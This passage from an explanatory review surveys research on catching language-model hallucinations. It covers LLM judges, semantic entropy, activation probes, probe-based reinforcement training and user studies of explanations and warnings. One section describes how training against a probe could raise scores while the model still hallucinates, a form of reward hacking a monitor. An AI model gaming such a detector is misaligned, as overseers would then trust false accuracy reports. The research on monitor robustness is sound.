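People can't read every answer, so developers and researchers often use a second model as a judge, as several of the studies above did. Showing the judge the reasoning might help it find mistakes. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. Each judge marked every answer right or wrong, once without seeing the reasoning and once with it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's figures.

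| Judge | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning | Share of passed answers that were right, without reasoning | Share of passed answers that were right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 47% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 38% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 49% | 69% |

Qwen3-8B was already too lenient a judge, and when it saw the reasoning, its approval gave little indication that an answer was correct. Only 25% of the answers it accepted were right, barely more than if answers had been picked at random. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, the answering model placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a coherent explanation that led to the wrong woman. Weaker judges tended to accept explanations like this.

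Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to reject many wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9% before it saw the reasoning. A provider that used it as a filter would show users fewer errors but withhold many good answers, much as the two-answer safeguard did on SimpleQA.

Persuasive writing influenced even the stronger judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge passed more answers than it did without the reasoning, including wrong ones. Style also affected the judges' decisions. Tu and colleagues began the reasoning with four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. On a set where 44.8% of the answers were right, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%.

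Having a model check itself brought no obvious improvement. In another test, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers immediately after giving them and marked 61.4% of them correct, although only 36.6% were.

The judges in this study had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Allowing reasoning may not fully solve the problem, however, because *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning makes hallucination detectors more accurate overall but can make them miss more hallucinations at critical settings.

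Models have also done badly at judging whether references are real. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with access to search and step-by-step reasoning on 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Rao and colleagues built a link checker in 83 lines of code that requests the page and, if it is missing, looks for an archived copy, rather than judging whether the reference looks plausible.

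## Can internal signals detect and reduce false statements?

A link checker can't check a claim that has no link, such as a false birthday in an ordinary chat, but there may be other signs that the claim is wrong. The model's answers to a question may vary when it hasn't learned the fact, and its activations may differ when it writes something false. Software could use these signs to warn the user or block the answer, and developers could use them to train the model.

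### Measuring how much the answers vary

The simplest method needs only the model's answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer about the capital of France. Another language model makes this judgement. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

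$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes says KRAS G12D. Suppose five attempts produce "KRAS G12C", "It targets KRAS G12C", "The G12C mutant of KRAS", "KRAS G12D" and "It targets KRAS G12D". Three answers have one meaning and two have the other, so

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

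Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. Grouping by exact wording would give 1.61 in this example, and also if all five answers had named the right target in different words.

Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers per question, detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Wording-based entropy and a simple probe of the models' activations each scored about 0.69. For longer texts, the researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer them.

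As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the method is designed for confabulations and misses errors that a model repeats. If a model says all five times that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the entropy is 0, as it would be if the model gave the right answer five times. The method can also raise false alarms. When Llama 2 dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one attempt and "1 October 1998" in others, the software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

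### Probes for false names, dates and citations

Using a probe takes much less compute than generating ten answers to every question, because the model has already computed the activations while writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model produces it, so software can flag a false name in the middle of a long answer.

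The researchers had several open models write detailed answers about people, court cases, science and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labeled it as supported or not. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the models' activations. They gave each name or date the score of its highest-scoring token, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002". They also trained a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and can therefore slightly change what the model writes.

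The table gives AUROC figures for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematics results are the most encouraging because neither test was part of the training data. The gap between the linear probe and semantic entropy is smaller for some short answers. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.92 and semantic entropy 0.91.

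A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 still misses many errors and raises many false alarms. On LongFact, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the false items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the true ones. If a text contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them false, a probe with these rates catches about 14 of the false ones and flags 8 true ones. The same probe becomes less useful to readers as the model improves. If only 5 of the 100 are false, it catches 3 or 4 and flags 9 or 10 true ones, so most of its warnings are wrong.

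The researchers also used the probe to stop answers on SimpleQA. Without it, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping whenever a token's score passed a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for real products.

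Their figures also depend on Claude's labels, which contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted false details in passages from Wikipedia, Claude missed 19% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The focus on names and dates also leaves out false connections between real things, such as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. The probes sometimes flag these errors, but the researchers did not design them to do so.

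### Whether a simple probe is enough

Many researchers have tried to improve detection with more elaborate probes. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that a simple one suffices. They gave three models of about seven or eight billion parameters a mixture of true and false answers that others had prepared, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the activations:

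$$\delta = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{true}}$$

Using only an answer's position along this direction, the researchers detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.834. When they removed the direction from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. A linear probe that also used the rest of the activations, with a penalty on large weights to stop it fitting noise, reached 0.952. None of twelve more complicated designs did better.

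Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that their small neural network outperformed a simpler linear probe on long answers, scoring 0.953 to the probe's 0.902. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of true items, the network caught 70.2% of the false ones and the linear probe 68.9%, a difference few users would notice.

The prepared answers are a bigger problem for the argument than the choice of probe. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained and tested on prepared answers scored 0.943. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction learned from those answers to answers the model wrote itself, the score was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. They therefore limit their conclusion to prepared answers. A model's activations when it processes someone else's false sentence may have little in common with its activations when it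 makes its own error, and only the latter would help a chatbot catch its mistakes.

### Detectors that recognised the test

A detector can score well without detecting falsehood if false answers share some other property. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the type of task was such a property in RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

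The researchers wrote a rule that flagged all texts based on structured data and no others, and it had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, the leading detector based on the model's internal workings, scored 0.73 to 0.75. But within the structured-data texts, where the rule can't separate true from false, one version of ReDeEP scored 0.40. Much of its overall score probably came from recognising the task.

Performance also fell sharply on new data. A linear probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on that dataset but only 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The more elaborate detectors did little better. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with simple rules of this kind and testing it on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

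*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for such shortcuts on a larger scale, with 22 detection methods, six test sets and twelve models. Four of the test sets put a correct and a false answer in the same prompt. To measure how much the wording revealed, the researchers scored answers by comparing their text, without using a language model. This text comparison reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular test.

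The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, their own probe, uses changes in activations between layers. SAPLMA is a 2023 method that they ran as a linear probe on a single layer. In RAGTruth and HaluBench, the prompt doesn't contain the answers.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text only | 0.98 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
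| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

When the researchers repeated the HaluEval test with answers the model wrote freely, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. DRIFT and SAPLMA performed well on HaluBench across all twelve models, averaging 0.88, but neither worked on RAGTruth.

The paper's text and results table disagree in places. The text says the comparison of wording scores near chance on HaluBench, but the table lists 0.77. If the table is right, part of the 0.91 may also come from wording. The text also says every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists one at 0.78. The HaluEval shortcut is clear either way, but the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is much less certain.

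### Recall and truth

Using internal signals to detect false statements has another limit, which good test data would not remove. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly indicate whether a model is recalling something it learned, and that false answers can also come from recall.

Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the researchers count as correct. The same association can also lead it to produce the false statement that he was born there. For an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, the model may have no such association and produce a plausible city instead.

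To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If the prediction changed more than it did for an average right answer, they classed the error as coming from a learned association. The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B. The first two rows give the AUROC for telling errors from right answers. The last row gives the share of new errors that the model declined to make after the researchers trained it to refuse errors of the same kind.

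| | Errors without a learned association | Errors through a learned association |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Refused after training | 82% | 33% |

The selection method produced some of this similarity between association errors and right answers, because the researchers chose errors that depended on the name more strongly than an average right answer did. But the two groups were also similar in parts of the computation that the selection did not use. This result is consistent with the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were active when the model invented an answer about a familiar name.

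Association errors made up only 16% of all LLaMA's errors, so a detector could miss many of them and still perform well on average. They made up a larger share of errors on popular subjects, which users are more likely to ask about. The share rose from about 1% for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page visits to 29% for those with the most. Detectors based on repeated answers also performed poorly on these errors, so adding semantic entropy to a probe would not solve the problem. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against outside sources instead. They tested only short factual completions on two small open models, and larger models may separate the two kinds of error better.

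### Why the results differ

A probe learns whatever distinguishes false answers from true ones in its training data, which may be the wording of prepared answers, the type of task, or the absence of a learned association. The probe still works on new data if the same difference exists there, as Obeso and colleagues' probes did on medical answers, but otherwise its score falls to chance. Lee and colleagues found that the directions for different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A probe trained on one of their datasets would therefore use a direction mostly unrelated to the one needed for another.

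This doesn't explain the failure on RAGTruth, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained and tested on the same collection. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth with ordinary linear probes. A separate open model reads the documents, the question and the finished answer without generating any text, and the probe uses that model's activations.

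The difference is most likely due to the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 answers with human labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 500 and kept a fifth for testing, so DRIFT had to learn 49,164 weights from 400 answers. Farquhar and colleagues also trained their probe on 400 examples per dataset, and it did much worse than semantic entropy. Rathmayr's team found that even 15,090 answers were too few for an unrestricted probe. On their largest observer, such a probe separated its training examples almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on new ones. Limiting each probe to the 512 main patterns in the activations nearly closed the gap between training and test performance.

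The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, because DRIFT reached 0.91 on HaluBench after training on 400 HaluBench answers. Different observers and labels may also have contributed. Neither study trained the same probe once on 400 RAGTruth answers and once on 15,090, which would test the effect of data size directly.

The task shortcut also doesn't explain most of Rathmayr and colleagues' result. When they measured each of the three tasks separately, the average for their largest observer fell only from 0.894 to 0.859. Their task is easier in one respect than judging Obama's birthplace, because the observer receives both the documents and the answer and can compare them. Judging a claim about the world may require a fact the observer never learned.

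Reading the observer's activations also worked better than asking it to judge the answer. The four observers scored between 0.42 and 0.73 when asked whether part of an answer was unsupported, although a better prompt might have helped. A conventional detector that reads only the text scored 0.864, and averaging its score with the best probe's raised the AUROC to 0.924. On HaluEval, the probes did well on questions but reached only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. A company using a probe should therefore train it on labeled answers from its own product and test it separately on each task.

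### Using probes to train a model

Detecting a false claim helps only if something is then done about it. The interpretability company Goodfire used probes to make a model correct its own text, then trained the model on how well it did. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the labels by checking claims through web searches. In an invented example, Gemma writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867.

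1. A probe locates the claims in the text, here "Paris" and "1867".
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. It flags "Paris", because she was born in Warsaw.
3. The software asks Gemma, in a separate conversation, to keep, retract or correct the claim. Gemma might write that she was in fact born in Warsaw, or that it isn't sure of the city.
4. A further probe scores the attempt, with one probe for retractions and another for corrections. A good correction must identify the mistake and replace it with something true. The original Gemma also grades whether the text is readable and relevant.
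5. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma so that attempts with high scores become more likely.

Probes make this affordable. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every attempt.

When the trained model is in use, it writes 32 attempts for each flagged claim. The software picks the most common action, selects the attempt with the highest probe score, and inserts it into the text before Gemma continues. With the full system, the number of hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model.

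| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections in the running text lead to fewer false claims later | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections fix the flagged claims, minus any new errors | 13 |

Someone who downloaded the trained model and ran it without the probes would get only the 10 points. The biggest contribution is the corrections' effect on the text that follows. If Gemma corrects Curie's birthplace, it is less likely to invent a Parisian childhood for her, and it may also be more careful about other claims. Much of this effect doesn't require training. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports a 24.9% reduction from corrections in the untrained model's running text.

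The monitor caught 56 of every 100 false claims that the trained model made. Of those 56, Gemma corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24. Of the claims the monitor flagged, 85% were false.

The model made 63.6 checkable claims per answer before training, 63.4 after training, and 59.1 with corrections in the text, so the reduction did not come from saying much less. The trained model's scores on most standard tests hardly changed, although it lost two points on MMLU. Repeated corrections occasionally made the text break down.

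The main weakness of the evidence is that Gemini both produced the training labels and graded the final results, using the same instructions and tools. If Gemini mislabeled a claim, the probes could learn the mistake, Gemma could learn it from the probes, and Gemini would then grade it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but an independent grader would provide better evidence that the 58% reflects factual accuracy rather than agreement with Gemini.

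### Whether training wears out the detector

A probe that tracks falsehood today may stop doing so once a developer trains a model to get good scores from it. Training rewards any change that raises the score, whether or not it makes the model's claims more accurate. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, those activations could change until the probe no longer detects the model's false claims. The scores would then improve even though the model still hallucinates.

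As a safeguard, Goodfire runs the scoring probes on a copy of the original Gemma that stays frozen during training. This copy reads the text that the trained model writes, so changes to the trained model's activations affect the score only if they change that text.

The safeguard doesn't rule out false text that scores well on the frozen copy. For example, if the correction probe tends to favor confident sentences with precise dates, training could produce more of them whether or not the dates are true. The readability and relevance grades prevent nonsense but not this kind of error.

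The detector seems to have kept working after training. Gemini's grading showed more corrections succeeding as training went on, so the scores hadn't risen without real improvement. The scoring probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's. But the training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation could change the result. A developer who trained for longer would need to keep checking fresh samples against outside sources and keep at least one detector out of the training.

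### What works without access to the weights

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could run all of these methods on their own models. Outsiders can't read those models' activations, so they have fewer options.

| Method | What it requires | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from counts of answers | Several answers to the same question | Yes |
| Semantic entropy from probabilities | The probabilities of the tokens as well | Only if the provider supplies them |
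| Probe on the model's own activations | The weights, or the provider's cooperation | No |
| Probe on an observer model | The finished answer, any source documents and an open model to read them | Yes |
| Features as Rewards | The weights, and the ability to train them | No |

A law firm could therefore use an observer probe to check a closed model's summary of a contract. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on one high-end graphics processor. The models that wrote the answers all dated from 2023, and GPT-4 hallucinated in only 9.3% of its answers. The probe's standard threshold worked poorly for models that hallucinate this rarely, so the firm would have to set its own threshold.

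An observer model is less suitable for checking facts from memory. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. But they did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because those models stated true facts that the smaller observer had never learned. If the law firm asked a leading closed model about an obscure but real court case, a small observer might flag the case as invented. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it compares only the closed model's own answers, but it would miss an invented case that the model named every time.

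## Do explanations, sources and warnings help people catch errors?

Flagging an invented court case helps a lawyer's client only if the lawyer then looks the case up. Most users get no such flag. They decide which answers to check with only the model's reasons, perhaps some links, and a warning under the chat window that the model can make mistakes. Researchers have tested all of these on people, usually by showing them a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept.

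### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and distinguishes three things that many studies conflate. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which a person can do without finding the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

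Suppose a chatbot gives two people the same wrong drug dose. One is skeptical and tries to verify it, but she opens a page about the drug's tablets instead of its syrup, sees nothing wrong and takes the dose. The other ignores the dose without checking it because he never trusts chatbots. A study that recorded only their decisions would count him as catching the error, although he would have ignored a correct dose too.

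All 18 studies in the review's summary table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when people rely less on wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they noticed the errors or only became more suspicious. Comparing how people treat right and wrong answers partly solves this, because someone who has only become more suspicious will reject more of both.

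### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from "Theta", an invented assistant that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows the share of people who agreed with Theta.

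| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered it with wrong answers by 10. When people got both, the explanation cancelled most of this protection against wrong answers. (People agreed with the wrong answers so often because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.)

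Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask one 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%. Asking again is one of the easier ways to expose a confabulation, so people who get an explanation may be less likely to discover the error.

Some people also misunderstand what such an explanation is. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine believed its explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The three who most strongly rejected this all knew a lot about language models.

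The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Most of those who clicked still ended up with the wrong answer, so opening a source shouldn't be counted as successful verification.

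These sources were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Tests of commercial systems have found links that are dead or don't support the claim beside them. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people catch errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. But the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other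 ways.

It doesn't follow that a provider should show sources and hide explanations. Let $q$ be the share of the model's answers that are right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, those who got both would answer more questions correctly than those who got only sources whenever

$$0.799q + 0.231(1-q) > 0.734q + 0.318(1-q)$$

which simplifies to $q > 0.57$. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 74% of the questions right with both and 69% with sources alone. Hiding the explanation would prevent some bad decisions but cause more, because people would reject more right answers. This is only a rough guide, since people might treat a model differently once they learned that it was usually right.

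### Which kinds of explanation help

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants could follow the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

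One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 46% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 46% | 41.9% |
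| Summary of the trace | 66% | 49% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74% | 42% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 40.9% |

The rejection rates are 100% minus the paper's figures for accepted wrong answers. Another table in the paper implies slightly different rates of 47% with no explanation and 45% with the full trace.

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", which is stronger than their figures support. People who saw reasoning traces accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and rejected wrong ones almost as often as before. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw no explanation. The group that saw arguments both for and against an answer also scored 60.4%.

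The last column shows what the researchers call false trust, which was highest among people who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that these people knew too little about the subject to tell a right answer from a wrong one without help. The abstract's phrase fits the one-sided argument better, because that argument led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments for and against, but the evidence for this advantage is weak. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and the gap between 46% and 53% could easily be due to chance.

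Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning trace only 57% of the time. This is surprising because the trace might have influenced DeepSeek-R1's answer, whereas a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the argument after R1 had already answered.

Finding an explanation helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people found the reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

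### Errors in the reasoning and a confident tone

A reader who can't judge an answer may still be able to spot a mistake in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in a model's reasoning to measure how often people notice them. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and the model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

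| Planted error | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| None | 15.5% |

People had the most trouble noticing what was missing, presumably because no sentence looked suspicious. Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, appearing in about 56% to 68% of the samples. This supports the concern of Wachter and her co-authors that answers can mislead by leaving out context, although some readers may have thought the missing steps too obvious to state.

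People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 versus 4.21 out of 7). Those who reported the error agreed less, at 3.30.

The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in some versions and "definitely" in others. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and trust in the model hardly changed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. It is also unclear how far the result applies to factual questions, since people had their own moral opinions about the situations and might have judged the reasoning by whether they liked its conclusion.

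### General warnings

If a chatbot wrote "might" only where it was unsure, readers would know which claims to check. The usual warning can't show them this because it is the same under every answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students.

The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their minds. Half the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

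The title is stronger than this result justifies. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so there was no clear error to catch, and a student who ignored the advice wasn't necessarily right to do so. The experiment measured whether the warning made ChatGPT less influential, not whether it helped students separate good advice from bad.

The students also trusted ChatGPT very little to begin with. Researchers measure the influence of advice by how far people move from their own answer towards it, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they adopt it). The average here was 0.15, half of what earlier studies of advice had typically found, so a warning could hardly have lowered it much further. Users who trust chatbots more might respond differently to a warning.

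Finally, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds without the warning.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a similar warning had a small but useful effect. They asked 419 people to rate answers from GPT-3.5 from 1 to 5, where 5 meant completely accurate. Some answers were true, some contained subtle inventions and some contained blatant ones. In one example, "white" became a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and a shade of neon green in the blatant version.

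| Type of answer | Average rating without a warning | Average rating with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people doubt the false answers more, but not the true ones. The share of blatant inventions that people rated as inaccurate rose from 48.4% to 57.4%. For subtle inventions it rose from 25.3% to 31.8%, so people still missed about two thirds of them. People liked and shared false answers about as often as before, although they clicked "dislike" more.

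A classroom trial in Toronto points in the same direction but is less conclusive. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports on 199 computer science students who had access to a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment in spring 2024. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to verify the information. The tutor often gave bad advice on the first question, and students' average score fell after they consulted it, by 0.05 out of 1 mark among those who saw reminders and by 0.14 among those who didn't. The difference has a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

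Across the class, students became more confident in their answers as their scores fell. The researchers also showed some students the tutor's full instructions, a form of transparency. This didn't improve scores, but these students' confidence rose less than that of students who saw no such information.

No student mentioned the reminders in their written comments. Many wanted citations, accuracy figures or a tutor that was reliable in the first place. One student wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A warning does roughly the opposite by making the user responsible for checking.

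### Rejecting bad advice without losing good advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a general warning with two other ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from an American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After giving their own answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again.

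One group got plain advice, and another got the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words that the model had given a low probability. The last group got an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out what the advice was.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. If $H$ is the share of helpful advice that people followed and $B$ is the share of unhelpful advice that they followed, their measure of appropriate reliance is

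$$R = \frac{H}{B}$$

A person who follows 80% of the helpful advice and 40% of the unhelpful advice has an $R$ of 2. Someone who follows both equally often has an $R$ of 1, however trusting or suspicious they are. The table gives the results for the logic questions.

| Advice | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
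| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both made people follow unhelpful advice less often, but people also tended to follow helpful advice less often. Neither clearly improved $R$. This is the same trade-off as with filters that block right answers along with wrong ones, except that here the user does the filtering.

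The reminder did better, improving $R$ with a p-value of 0.04. But the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for this, so that result could be luck. On the jars, the reminder didn't significantly improve $R$. Together, the two Toronto studies suggest that a reminder may help a little with some tasks, and adding one takes almost no effort.

On the logic questions, people also gained more confidence when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one. Feeling certain after consulting a model is therefore a bad reason to skip a check.

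### Why specific cues seem to do better

A warning under every answer can't tell the reader which answers are false. Bayes' rule shows why. After a reader sees a cue, such as a warning or a contradiction, the odds that the answer is false should become

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{true})}$$

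A warning that appears on every answer doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is wrong for a reader who already knew how often the model was wrong. In Kim and colleagues' materials, by contrast, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction and none of the 12 for right answers did, so anyone who noticed one had a strong reason to reject the answer.

A good internal detector could provide such a cue. For the strongest probe that Obeso and colleagues tested, the last fraction would be about 7, so a reader with time for only a few checks would find far more errors by starting with the names and dates it flagged. None of the experiments described here tested whether people would use a probe this way.

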